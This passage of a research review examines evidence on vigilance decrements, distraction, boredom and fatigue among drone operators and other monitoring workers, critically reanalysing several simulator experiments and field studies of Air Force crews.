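A change in the coding could explain the difference. Reclassifying about half an hour of his session from distracted to divided, perhaps because he was glancing up from a phone, would lower his figure from 45% to a third. But the same change should also have lowered other people's figures, and the group average in the 2013 paper is still almost half.

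The higher figure, 45%, is probably the right one. According to the 2013 abstract, four of the top five performers were distracted for more than one-third of the time. The top performer was distracted for 10% of the session, so those four must include the man in second place, which conflicts with the lower figure of slightly less than a third. The 45% figure also comes with a full breakdown that adds up to 100%. The lower figure may be a slip or may refer to a different calculation.

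By the higher figure, he was distracted for nearly half the session, which is close to the group average of 44%. His performance barely suffered, and he did better than nearly everyone else.

### Did distraction help?

MIT News reported that operators "were less bored, and performed better, with a little distraction". HuffPost UK's *'Drone Pilots Are More Effective When Distracted' Reports MIT* made a broader claim in its headline and added that the Navy should consider building in distractions or busywork. But the MIT News article included a counterexample, as the person with the highest score had also paid the most attention.

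Across the whole group, higher vigilance predicted better performance, according to Mkrtchyan and colleagues' summary of Hart's analysis. If distraction generally helped, the less vigilant operators should have done better.

The statement about the top five is what one would expect if distraction made no difference. Participants were distracted for an average of 44% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so a bell curve would put about 70% of them above one third. A random group of five would then include at least four above that mark slightly more than half the time. A comparison with the bottom five would be more useful, because if they were also distracted for more than a third of the time, passing that threshold would not help explain why the top five did well.

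Cause and effect are also unclear, because the researchers varied the rate of prompts but did not tell some people to concentrate and others to read a book. Skill may lead to distraction if capable operators finish the necessary work quickly and then feel free to look away. Several participants in the follow-up described something close to this. After their first session, they knew the interface better and felt less need to watch it to be satisfied with how the mission was going.

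The same caution applies to the finding that attentive people scored higher. MIT News reported that conscientiousness was common among the top performers, and conscientious people might both watch the screen more and take more care over each decision. If so, making a less conscientious person watch the screen might not produce the same score. Still, the link between attention and score draws on everyone in the sample. The case for distraction rests mainly on one man whom the researchers singled out after seeing the results, and in a sample this small, somebody was bound to do well in an unusual way.

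If several of the poor performers also switched attention periodically, the second-best performer may have succeeded for other reasons, such as quicker decisions or better search areas. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested his pattern more directly by using timed chimes to try to induce it in other people. His case shows only that a person can be away from this simulation for a large part of four hours and still finish close to the top.

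### Why short absences can be cheap

The likely reason is that most of the work could wait. Suppose an operator is away for half the session, in spells of five minutes, and a prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Half of the prompts will arrive while the operator is at the screen. The rest will wait two and a half minutes on average, so the average delay over all prompts is 75 seconds. The general rule is

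average delay = share of time away × length of each spell ÷ 2.

An operator who takes a single hour off is away for a quarter of the session, and the average delay is 0.25 × 60 ÷ 2, or seven and a half minutes. That is six times the delay of the operator who was distracted for twice as much time but in shorter stretches. This would explain how a man with an average amount of distraction could get an outstanding score, if the others were distracted in longer stretches. It also suggests that the total share of time distracted, which reporters quoted, is a poor guide to how quickly an operator will answer this kind of prompt.

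Prompts at regular intervals could improve the result further, because an attentive participant might learn to look up when the next one was due. An audible prompt would make switching even easier. In the follow-up, participants wore wireless headphones so they could hear the system's alerts from anywhere in the room.

Many of the events that matter to a drone crew are brief and trigger no sound. A man might leave a house, cross a yard and drive away within one minute. An operator who alternates five minutes away with five minutes at the screen will miss him completely if he appears during the first four minutes of an absence, which happens 40% of the time. An operator who takes one hour of the four off will miss him only about 25% of the time. For events this short, the total time away matters more than how the operator divides it, so the apparently successful strategy of alternating is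 the worse of the two.

Even operators who look at the right moment may have missed something they need. Gao compared the model with data from a defence target-tracking task and found that reduced attention did more harm when the task was difficult. An operator can read a colour code in a second, but deciding whether the man in the yard is the one the crew has been waiting for may depend on having seen who went in that morning. An operator who was on the phone at the time can't get that information from a glance at the screen later.

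Cummings and colleagues thought that people could manage distraction effectively by switching attention well, but they left open how often people should switch and for how long. *Boredom in the Workplace*, a later review, called for more naturalistic experiments that reflect boring workplaces. For drone crews, a realistic test would have to include events that last only seconds. If a door opens and closes within ten seconds, an operator who alternates between a minute of watching and a minute of looking away will miss it about four times in ten.

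## How fast does detection get worse in simulated drone missions?

The MIT volunteers received scores only for the whole mission, so the results don't show whether they detected less in the fourth hour than in the first. In other drone simulations, researchers measured accuracy at intervals through the watch. Accuracy fell within half an hour in some experiments, only after about 45 minutes in one, and not at all in another. The tasks differ too much to give a single safe watch length, but their differences help explain why the results disagree.

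### Detecting a threat and acting on it

In 2005, Gunn and colleagues had volunteers watch for threat warnings during a simulated drone mission. The volunteers detected fewer of the warnings as the 32.4-minute task went on, so half an hour was long enough for a decrement, much as it had been on Mackworth's clock. Detection declined even though the volunteers rated their workload well below the midpoint of the NASA scale.

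Two years later Parsons, Warm and colleagues ran a follow-up in which volunteers who spotted a threat could destroy it with the mouse. This time there was no vigilance decrement.

The added action gave people a reason to look and broke up the watching. If they could see the threat disappear, they also learned that they had been right, and Mackworth had already found that telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the action itself kept people attentive or whether feedback alone would have been enough. The earlier version is probably closer to a Reaper surveillance flight, since the crew mostly reports what it sees and goes on watching.

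### Two hours with software that was often wrong

Ryan Wohleber and colleagues (2019) tested whether a decrement would still appear when an operator switched between several jobs. They had 131 psychology students each supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The drones flew their routes automatically, and the students had about two small tasks a minute, including answering chat messages and clicking on warning lights.

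The two most important tasks involved still images. In the tank task, the student saw a photograph of two to seven tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. Software drew red boxes around the tanks it classified as enemies, and the student had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse the strike. In the shape task, the student had 30 seconds to count the diamonds among 19 to 26 green shapes. The software highlighted an answer, which the student could accept or change. The software was right 60% of the time for 64 of the students and 86.7% of the time for the other 67.

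The table shows how much accuracy changed from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a change of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Task and software reliability | 15–30 min | 30–45 | 45–60 | 60–75 | 75–90 | 90–105 | 105–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, 86.7% | −0.79 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.47 | −1.02 | −0.37 | +0.12 |
| Tanks, 60% | −0.29 | +0.05 | −0.62 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.99 | +0.17 |
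| Shapes, 86.7% | −0.49 | +0.37 | −0.81 | −0.07 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Shapes, 60% | −0.95 | −0.28 | −1.05 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.39 | +0.11 |

The clearest decrement was on the tank task with the less reliable software. Accuracy did not fall for the first 45 minutes, stayed below its starting level for the next hour and then recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. This decline came later than in most laboratory vigilance tasks, where most of the decrement occurs in the first 20 to 30 minutes. On the easier shape task, students did about as well in the second hour as at the start, or only slightly worse.

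Some of the fluctuations probably have nothing to do with vigilance. Each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so two or three difficult ones could lower the average. Both groups also did worse at the same times, in the second and fourth quarter-hours on the shape task and between 75 and 90 minutes on the tank task, as would be expected if they saw the same images and some batches were harder than others. The best evidence for a real decrement is therefore the gap between the groups from 90 to 105 minutes, when accuracy on the tank task was down by 1.99 standard deviations with poor software but only 0.37 with good software.

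Wohleber and colleagues think the late recovery came from a final burst of effort, because students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Comparing only the first and last quarter-hours would have shown no decrement. Drone crews also know when their relief is due, but a burst of effort in the last 15 minutes of an eight-hour shift would not improve detection in the hours before it.

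Wohleber and colleagues suggest that even light work slowly drained the students' mental resources and that falling motivation made this worse. The evidence for falling motivation is good. Students reported feeling far less engaged after the two hours than before, by 1.31 standard deviations, though no more distressed. After 45 minutes they also let more images time out without opening them. Depletion doesn't easily explain the recovery, because the students had no rest before the last quarter-hour. They may still have had some resources in reserve and chosen to use them only when the end was near.

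### Why students relied on the software less

On the tank task, students relied on the software less over the two hours, especially those with the less reliable software. The shape task showed no clear trend. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the software more. According to one account of fatigue, people low on energy lower their standards to save effort, and the easiest way to do that here was to accept whatever the software recommended. Fatigued drivers in simulators, for instance, are more likely to switch on the automation.

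Wohleber and colleagues explain this by treating the software's advice as extra work. A student who considers the advice has to examine the tanks and also decide whether to believe the red boxes. A tired student can save effort by skipping that decision and looking only at the tanks. On this view, the students saved effort as predicted, but they did so by checking the software less rather than by looking at the picture less.

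Learning may also have contributed. At the start, students agreed with the software more often than its accuracy warranted, and those with the poorer version then had two hours to notice that it was wrong on two images in five. However, they had already practised for about an hour with software of the same reliability, so they should have had some idea of its error rate before the watch began.

The measure itself could also produce a decline. The researchers counted a student as relying on the software whenever the two gave the same answer, but a student who ignores the software will still agree with it some of the time. In a choice between two answers, if the software is right with probability r and the student is independently right with probability a, then

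chance of agreeing = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a).

Suppose a student ignores the software throughout and fatigue cuts the student's own accuracy from 90% to 70%. Agreement with software that is 86.7% accurate would fall from 79% to 65%, although the student's trust in it never changed. Agreement with software that is 60% accurate would fall only from 58% to 54%. The measure could therefore account for part of the decline among students with the more accurate software, but not for the larger decline among the others.

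By the end, students agreed with the software less often than it was right. The same would be true of anyone who ignored the software and made some mistakes, so the students may well have stopped consulting it. If so, it is unclear whether the cause was fatigue or their experience with the software. Repeating the study with 95% reliable software would help separate the two, because experience would then give students little reason to ignore it. Lower reliance doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because the two did not rise and fall together.

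### Soldiers at four events a minute

The US Army study by Kelley and colleagues compared a quieter and a busier version of the same task. The participants were 22 soldiers, 21 of them men, who were not drone operators. They had slept at least six hours and gone without caffeine for at least 16 hours. They sat in a training simulator for the Army's Gray Eagle and Shadow drones and watched a map on a tablet, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. Each soldier did two hours at four events a minute and two hours at 19 a minute, with a 15-minute break between, and returned for a second session on another day. Some did the quiet half first and others the busy half.

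On the first day, accuracy in the quiet condition averaged about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% for the rest of the two hours. Each 15-minute period contained 60 events, so the average soldier went from about five errors per period to 12. In the busy condition, accuracy averaged 91% and showed no significant change. Each period contained 285 events, so the average soldier made about 26 errors per period, more than twice as many as in the worst periods of the quiet condition.

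This is only weak evidence that a quiet watch does more harm than a busy one. When the researchers analysed both conditions together, they found no significant effect on accuracy. They then analysed each separately and found a change over time in the quiet condition (p = 0.05) but no significant change in the busy one. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the two differ. On the second day, accuracy in the busy condition also fell, and was again highest in the first 15 minutes (p = 0.047). It is safer to conclude that accuracy began to fall within half an hour at four events a minute, and that it is unclear whether 19 a minute protects against this.

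Kelley and colleagues reported the percentage of correct responses without a separate false-alarm rate, so their data can't show whether participants lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in a laboratory task and attributed the decrement to participants' growing caution.

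The quiet condition was also less monotonous than the event rate suggests. Every two minutes, a sound prompted the soldiers to rate their current workload from one to five. Most gave the same number all session, and the researchers discarded the ratings, but the interruptions may have helped keep the soldiers awake. Detection might have declined more steeply without them.

### A contradiction in the response times

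Averaged over both conditions, the soldiers took 1,035 milliseconds to respond in the first 15-minute period, 1,213 in the second and 1,283 in the third, after which their times levelled off. They slowed by about a quarter of a second in total, which is too little to matter when, for example, a man takes a minute to cross a yard.

The comparison between the quiet and busy conditions is unusable as printed. Kelley and colleagues write that soldiers responded more slowly in the quiet condition, and repeat this in their discussion, but they give a mean response time of 1,051 milliseconds for the quiet condition and 1,449 for the busy one. Most likely somebody swapped the two means, in which case the text is right and the quiet condition slowed responses by about 0.4 seconds. But somebody could also have misread the means when writing the text.

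The report also gives the same test statistic, F(7, 140) = 3.94, for the effect of workload and the effect of time. The first number in the brackets should be one less than the number of conditions compared, which is 7 for eight quarter-hours but 1 for two workloads, so at least one of the figures looks like a copying error. Until someone checks the original data, this study isn't sound evidence that underload slows responses.

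### A second task, a bright light and brain activity

On the second day, Kelley and colleagues tested two treatments against a control group that did the task as before. One group had to keep the drone's camera pointed at a target by hand while watching the map. Another wore a visor with a bright blue-green lamp for five minutes before the task and five more during the break. The pandemic cut recruitment short and technical faults spoiled two soldiers' data, leaving two groups of five and one of ten.

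In the quiet condition, accuracy seemed to change differently over time in the three groups. The control group's accuracy declined steadily. The light group's declined for an hour and then improved, while that of the group with the extra task declined much like the control group's until the last 15 minutes, when it improved. An overall test suggested that these patterns differed (p = 0.025), but none of the 24 follow-up comparisons met the stricter threshold that the researchers set to account for the number of comparisons. Neither treatment affected response times, and accuracy in the busy condition did not depend on the group.

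The researchers call these data inconclusive at best, which seems right. In a group of five, one soldier who drops by 20 percentage points for a quarter-hour lowers the group's average by four. The late improvement in the extra-task group might be the same end-of-session effect that appeared among Wohleber's students. The experiment is too small to be evidence for or against giving operators a second task.

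The soldiers wore scalp electrodes throughout for an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) over the front of the brain were slightly stronger in the busy condition than in the quiet one, at 0.855 against 0.849 on the study's logarithmic scale. The difference was statistically significant, but Kelley and colleagues note that it contradicts earlier research, including a 2020 study that Kelley worked on. Alpha waves (9 to 13 cycles a second) and beta waves (14 to 30) did not differ between the conditions.

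Soldiers who rated the busy condition as more demanding tended to have stronger alpha waves (r = 0.447, p = 0.048). This agrees with the 2020 study, but it was the only significant result among six possible correlations (three bands in two conditions). If the six were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about a quarter of the time. The researchers compared brain activity with workload, not with missed targets, so the recordings can't yet show when a soldier is about to miss something.

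### How quiet is a quiet condition?

The Army and MIT experiments called very different event rates "low", and the other drone studies widen the range. In a 2017 study by Lin, which Kelley and colleagues cite, low-workload sessions had six events a minute and high-workload sessions had 14. The table converts each rate to events an hour.

| Study | Length of watch | What counted as an event | Condition | Events an hour |
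|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | 2 hours in each condition | A symbol to respond to on a map | High | 1,140 |
| Lin | 1 hour | A task in a drone simulation | High | 840 |
| Lin | 1 hour | A task in a drone simulation | Low | 360 |
| Kelley and colleagues | 2 hours in each condition | A symbol to respond to on a map | Low | 240 |
| Wohleber and colleagues | 2 hours | Any task, including about 60 images to judge | Low | About 120 |
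| MIT experiment | 4 hours | A prompt that needed an input | Low | 2, 3 or 6 |

Kelley's soldiers and the MIT volunteers could have got worse for different reasons even if their performance had fallen by the same percentage. The soldiers had something to do every 15 seconds, so, unlike the MIT volunteers, they had little time to pick up a phone.

The studies also use different kinds of events. Deciding whether a tank's gun barrel is slightly too long takes more effort than noticing that a symbol has changed, so an hour with 60 images may be harder than an hour with 240 symbols. Plotting the decrement against the event rate across studies would therefore mostly show differences between tasks.

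Most experiments include so many events because researchers need enough in each part of the watch to estimate accuracy and plot its decline. At one event every 30 minutes, a volunteer meets eight in four hours, and a single miss changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. A fall from 92% to 80%, as in the Army study, could not be detected in one person's results. The researcher would need a very large sample or a continuous measure, such as where people look. The best measurements of accuracy therefore come from the conditions least like a drone crew's shift. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that real missions often have fewer events than their quiet condition and that the rate is unlikely to stay constant.

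### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

Some researchers doubt that results like these apply to working operators. Mackie raised the problem in 1987, and Casner and Schooler returned to it in 2015. In real monitoring jobs, people often break from watching to talk to a colleague, answer a radio call or fill in a log. These interruptions may prevent the decline seen in volunteers who watch ovals alone. Hancock (2013) attributed more of the decline to the experiments' design. In his view, the typical laboratory display bores people and takes away their sense of control, and a well-designed workplace need not do either.

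Parsons and colleagues' experiment supports Hancock, since a decrement disappeared when people could act on what they found. Inspecting metal for flaws is another example. In laboratory studies, inspectors' performance dropped by 1% to 5% between the first and second halves of sessions lasting 60 or 90 minutes. This decrement did not appear in the field, where inspectors worked at their own pace for four hours and decided when to rest. Hemmerich and colleagues also acknowledge that studies do not always find a decrement, and cite an argument that it is easier to see in a group's average than in one person's results.

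Warm and his colleagues replied that better displays would not remove the problem, because automation keeps turning operators into observers. Wohleber's results give this some support. The students in that study switched between seven kinds of task and authorised or refused a strike on each image, yet their accuracy on the hard task still fell. It fell later than in simpler laboratory tasks, so variety may have delayed the decrement without preventing it. This later decline also raises a doubt about Parsons's result. If that experiment was about as long as the 32-minute one it followed up, it may have ended before a decrement had time to appear.

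*Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (2007) reports a similar result from a longer test, in which people searched images for four hours. They detected less in each of the last three hours than in the first. Their sensitivity stayed the same, but they grew more cautious, gave up on each image sooner and spent less of that time searching. This can happen in any workplace where managers measure output but nobody checks for misses. A sensor operator who scans a compound every few minutes could also shorten each scan without noticing.

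Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still call the decline "one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology", but how large it is on a real shift remains unclear. Evidence from real shifts is scarce even in air traffic control, which researchers have studied for much longer than drone work. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review from August 2026, covers mainly simulations. Only four of its studies used real shifts or realistic settings, and none of the models for predicting a decline had been validated on live data.

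The objection is strongest for jobs with natural interruptions and weakest for drone crews, because a signal may be gone before a break ends. Hancock's explanation is also not reassuring about a crew ordered to watch one house until morning, because that crew has little control over its work.

### Drone experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent drone studies have mostly examined how much one person can handle. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to examine how coordinating several remotely piloted aircraft burdens a crew as the number of aircraft and operators changes. Jia, in *Understanding Situation Awareness in Multi-UAV Supervision*, had people monitor simulated wildfires through video feeds from several drones, varying the number of targets and how the screen displayed them. Such studies will help designers decide how many drones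 to give each operator, but an operator who copes well with four feeds for a few minutes may not cope well after three hours.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) measured how many moving objects a person can keep track of, which is a very different question from how fast detection gets worse during a mission. Participants watched seven-second clips of a flock of drones in four colours. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip, and at the end participants named its colour and rated their mental workload from one to seven. A guess would be right a quarter of the time. The researchers changed the size of the swarm from clip to clip, partly to see whether the size of the previous swarm affected accuracy. They note that in practice software could often report a lost drone automatically.

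Two other studies more closely resemble a monitoring shift. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, published in October 2025, combined target detection with a tracking task to imitate the demands of operating a drone. Its premise is that vigilance researchers have relied heavily on tightly controlled tasks and need more realistic ones. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had people monitor the autopilot of a simplified aircraft while a camera recorded their eye movements. They treat withdrawing from the task and losing vigilance as separate problems, which researchers cannot distinguish using accuracy scores like the Army's.

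In the existing swarm clips, a drone vanishes every time, so participants always know there is something to find. The clips could test vigilance if a drone vanished in only one out of a hundred. A two-hour session of a thousand clips would then include about ten disappearances, and the researchers could see whether people who track a large swarm easily at the start can still do it at the end.

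## Are operators slower to handle an emergency after a quiet spell?

When a drone's engine loses oil pressure, the pilot has to notice the reading, work out the cause and then carry out the right checklist. Hours of quiet could slow any of these steps, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. For instance, a loud alarm would get a drowsy pilot's attention but wouldn't help them find the cause.

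Most vigilance experiments test how well people notice an event, not the steps they take afterwards. Kelley's soldiers, for example, only had to press a key for each event. The few researchers who have studied the later steps disagree about whether a quiet spell makes people worse at them.

### One alarm in four hours

Thornburg, Peterse and Liu (2012), in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, had 36 volunteers monitor a simulated nuclear reactor for four hours. None had worked in a nuclear plant, and they trained for only 10 to 15 minutes. They sat three to a room, but each had a separate reactor with a different fault, so they couldn't help each other.

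The volunteers had little to do before the alarm. A question appeared in a chat box every 20 minutes, and every 30 minutes they copied down some readings and rated their boredom, workload and fatigue. Half of them could also use the internet, phones and books, while the rest were not allowed to do anything unrelated to the task.

Each volunteer had one alarm, after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. To clear it, they had to identify the fault, find the matching procedure in a binder and follow it step by step. The researchers expected this to take about 20 minutes. Only 22 of the 36 volunteers (61%) cleared the alarm, and those who did took 51 minutes on average.

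| Alarm after | Time left to clear it | No distractions | Distractions allowed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 150 minutes | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| 2.5 hours | 90 minutes | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3.5 hours | 30 minutes | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Total | – | 14 of 18 (78%) | 8 of 18 (44%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |

### A later alarm left less time

The success rate fell steeply as the wait grew longer, but longer waits also left less time for the job. The session ended after four hours, so the last group had 30 minutes for a job that took most people longer. Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered the group's success rate. They instead use the middle group to argue that one more hour of waiting was enough to reduce success.

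However, the middle group also had only 90 minutes to finish, instead of 150. Successful volunteers with access to distractions took 68 minutes on average, so some of those who failed may have needed more than 90.

Clearance times also differed significantly between the groups, but the volunteers who succeeded after the longest wait were faster than those who succeeded after the shortest. Nobody in the longest-wait group can have taken more than 30 minutes. The successful volunteers in the shortest-wait group must have averaged at least 34 minutes for the overall average to reach 51, even if everyone in the middle group used the full 90. The difference probably arose because slow volunteers in the longest-wait group ran out of time and were left out of the average.

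A fairer comparison would be how many people in each group cleared the alarm within 30 minutes. Without it, the experiment can't show how much of the fall from 92% to 33% came from the wait and how much from the deadline.

### Distractions and the slow response

The deadline is less of a problem when comparing volunteers with and without distractions, because both groups had the same mix of alarm times. Thornburg and colleagues found a significant difference in success (p = 0.046), but the evidence is only moderate. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples but ignores the alarm times, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for 14 successes out of 18 against eight out of 18. The researchers also suggest that distractions do more harm as the wait gets longer, but this is based on groups of six, and the differences at the two later alarm times were not significant.

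Successful volunteers took 41 minutes on average without distractions and 68 with them (p = 0.059). Noticing the alarm late can hardly explain the 27-minute gap. Across both groups, volunteers paid no attention to the main display 44% of the time, the same share as in Hart's drone experiment. If each lapse in attention lasted ten minutes, they would have seen the alarm about two minutes late on average.

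Most of the gap must therefore have another cause. Volunteers with distractions may have been slower to diagnose and resolve the fault, perhaps because they kept going back to their phones. Successful volunteers with distractions were also more likely to have had the earliest alarm, which left plenty of time to finish slowly (five of eight, compared with six of the 14 without distractions).

The time volunteers spent distracted before the alarm did not reliably predict their performance afterwards (p = 0.187). Those without phones often looked around the laboratory instead, so banning distractions did not keep them watching the reactor. The test seems to have included only people who cleared the alarm, judging by its reported degrees of freedom. If so, it can't show whether the 14 who failed had been more distracted than the rest.

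Gao reached a different conclusion after testing the attention model on data from a nuclear plant monitoring experiment, where performance was worse at lower levels of attention. Those data probably came from the same volunteers, so the two analyses aren't independent evidence.

### A hundred seconds to respond

A later MIT experiment gave everyone the same, much tighter deadline. In *The impact of rapid transitions in mental workload* (2014), Boyer had 30 people monitor a simulated missile defence system for three hours. Missiles approached twice, and each time the participant had 100 seconds to assign defences against them. The first attack came after 40, 100 or 160 minutes and was either easy or hard.

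People who faced a hard attack after 100 minutes performed worst, even though others waited 160 minutes. This suggests that readiness does not simply decline with time. The people whose first attack came at 100 minutes also had a weaker blood-flow response in the front of the brain, which Boyer measured by shining near-infrared light through the forehead.

Boyer, Cummings and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task*, almost certainly describe the same experiment. They say that engagement and "priming", which presumably means being mentally prepared for the attack, were lowest in the middle of the session. After 40 minutes the training is still fresh in people's minds, and after 160 minutes of a three-hour session they may expect something to happen before the end. Wohleber's students also improved towards the end of their session.

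This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Each of the six conditions had only about five people, so one or two weak performers could have made a group the worst. Boyer also found that attention just before the attack was among the best predictors of performance, along with video game use, agreeableness and the level of deoxygenated blood in the front of the brain. That fits the idea that engagement matters more than the length of the wait, but with four predictors and 30 people, some of these relationships may not appear in a new sample.

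### Drone simulations in which a change helped

In a 2020 drone simulation, people did better when their task load kept changing than when it stayed constant. Two papers describe the experiment, *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload* by Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues, and *Effects of Workload and Workload Transitions on Attention Allocation* by Moacdieh, Devlin and colleagues (2020).

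Twenty-one students each managed 16 simulated drones. Their main task was to watch the video feeds and press a button when a target appeared in a highlighted feed. They also rerouted drones away from no-fly zones, clicked on fuel leaks and answered chat messages. One of these smaller tasks came up about every 20 seconds.

Each student did four 15-minute runs. In one, three to five feeds were active throughout, and in another, 13 to 16 were. In the other two runs, the number rose from the low to the high level five times, either suddenly or in steps. Each busy phase lasted two minutes. The table gives the accuracy Devlin and colleagues report for the main and smaller tasks combined.

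| Phase | Constant load | Stepped rises | Sudden rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few active feeds | 85.8% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| Many active feeds | 73.0% | 82.3% | 81.6% |

In the busy phases, students also responded faster if the load had just risen than if it had been high all along. Moacdieh and Devlin's team found little difference between sudden and gradual rises, though they had expected sudden ones to do more harm.

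Moacdieh and colleagues found a benefit only on the smaller tasks, but the change in workload probably helped on the main task too. Main-task accuracy fell between the scores for constant low load (84%) and constant high load (58%), as it should when scores are averaged over runs that mix quiet and busy phases. If targets appeared in proportion to the number of active feeds, about 88% of them came in the busy phases of the sudden run. Students would then have found about 61% of targets if the change had not helped them, but they found 72%.

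A bigger doubt is whether the students improved through practice. According to Devlin and colleagues, everyone did the two constant runs on the first day and the two changing runs on the second. The students had trained for only five minutes, so another half hour of practice could easily have raised their scores in every phase. Moacdieh and colleagues write that they balanced the order of the runs between participants, which would largely rule practice out. The two accounts conflict, but Devlin and colleagues give more detail, including how many students followed each order and that the constant runs served as a baseline. Unless their account is wrong, the experiment can't separate the effect of changing load from that of practice.

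### Length of the wait, size of the surge or earlier engagement

Even if the improvement is real, the students never had a quiet spell comparable to a drone crew's. Their low-load phases lasted 20 seconds in the stepped run and 60 in the sudden one, and the smaller tasks continued throughout. Moacdieh and colleagues chose 15-minute runs partly to avoid a vigilance decrement. The students also had little to diagnose, since a fuel leak turned a bar yellow and one click fixed it. The experiment therefore tested noticing and simple responses in people who were already busy, whereas the reactor volunteers had to work through an unfamiliar procedure after hours of waiting.

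The longer experiments don't establish that the length of the quiet spell explains the conflicting results, though it is an obvious explanation. Thornburg's late group had less time to finish, and Boyer's late group did better than the middle group. Both experiments compared a long wait with a longer one. Neither included people who faced the same emergency after a busy spell, so they can't show how much slower someone is after waiting than after working.

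The difficulty of the surge probably matters as well. In Boyer's experiment, only the hard attack stood out at 100 minutes, and in Gao's model, inattention does more harm when the task is difficult. In an experiment by Ungar and colleagues (2005), which Devlin and colleagues review, people who went from two tasks to one did worse than a single-task baseline if the remaining task was hard, but better if it was easy. Having more to do doesn't necessarily make the task itself harder, though. The students coped with three or four times as many feeds, but they were still doing the same job as just before the surge.

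How engaged operators were before the emergency is the explanation that best fits the results. The drone students were working right up to each surge, and Boyer's worst-performing group faced the attack when engagement was supposedly at its lowest. Time spent distracted did not predict performance in the reactor experiment, which counts against this explanation, but distraction was measured from video, which can't show what people are thinking about.

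Devlin and colleagues cite older studies in which a change of load worsened performance, improved it or made no difference, and they list several studies under more than one of these results. In one study, by Cox-Fuenzalida (2007), people searched strings of digits for particular sequences and did worse after a sudden increase in load. Devlin and colleagues think that multitasking and repeated changes may explain why their students did better, since a rise in demand can prompt people to reconsider how much effort the job needs. A drone pilot whose engine fails once in a six-hour watch has had no earlier surges to learn from.

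### From a reactor to a drone crew

The reactor experiment resembles a drone shift in that people watch for hours and then suddenly have to follow a procedure. But its success rates should not be applied to drone crews. The volunteers were in their late teens or twenties, and Thornburg and colleagues suspect that the short training and the confusing wording of the procedures made performance more variable. Successful volunteers took more than twice the 20 minutes intended for the task, which suggests that many were still learning it during the emergency.

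A quiet spell may do less harm to a qualified drone pilot when the fault is familiar, because the pilot has practised emergency checklists and has a sensor operator in the next seat. An unusual fault, or two faults at once, would make the pilot's situation more like the volunteers'. Crews may also have to recognise a problem without an alarm, and their shifts are far longer than the longest wait in either MIT experiment.

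Researchers could measure the effect on working crews by simulating the same engine failure in the first or sixth hour of a shift, after either quiet watching or steady work. Every crew should have the same amount of time to respond. The researchers should record separately when the pilot first looks at the warning, opens the right checklist and completes it, because a crew that sees the warning at once may still lose minutes by opening the wrong checklist.

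## How bored and how tired are working drone crews?

Unlike simulator volunteers, who go home after a few hours and sleep at night, working drone crews come back the next day, sometimes at a different hour, and may have slept badly. US Air Force researchers have tested and surveyed crews several times since 2004, usually because commanders were worried about fatigue. Most crew members who were asked about boredom rated their work as at least moderately boring. Many were also exhausted, and the evidence suggests that shift work, long hours and thin staffing contributed more to this than monotonous monitoring did.

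### Before and after a shift

The most detailed field study took place in April and May 2005 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where Predator crews were flying missions over Iraq and Afghanistan. Thompson and colleagues tested 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff at the beginning and end of a shift. The unit had been operating around the clock at surge level for more than 1,000 days.

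Two-thirds of the participants rated their boredom as moderate or greater, including 11 of 12 pilots (92%) and eight of 13 sensor operators (62%). The gap may reflect their jobs, since the pilot mostly waits for malfunctions while the sensor operator steers a camera. But it could easily be chance in a group this small (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.16), and the researchers found no significant correlation between job and boredom.

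Before and after the shift, participants took a ten-minute test in which they pressed a button whenever a number appeared, at random intervals of one to ten seconds. The test is not much like drone work, but it is sensitive to lost sleep. Participants also did mental arithmetic.

| Measure | Change from start to end of shift |
|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 10.9% slower |
| Fastest tenth of responses | 7.1% slower |
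| Slowest tenth of responses | 17.8% slower |
| Lapses (responses over half a second) | No significant change |
| Correct arithmetic answers per minute | 5.1% fewer |

In Thompson and colleagues' study, the number of attention lapses did not change significantly over a shift, and even people's fastest responses became slower, which suggests a general slowing. In their discussion, however, they attribute the differences in performance to more frequent lapses. This explanation has some support, because the slowest responses slowed the most and crews finishing an evening shift had fewer lapses than those finishing a day or night shift. But different people worked the different shifts, so comparing shifts can't show that anyone lapsed more at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

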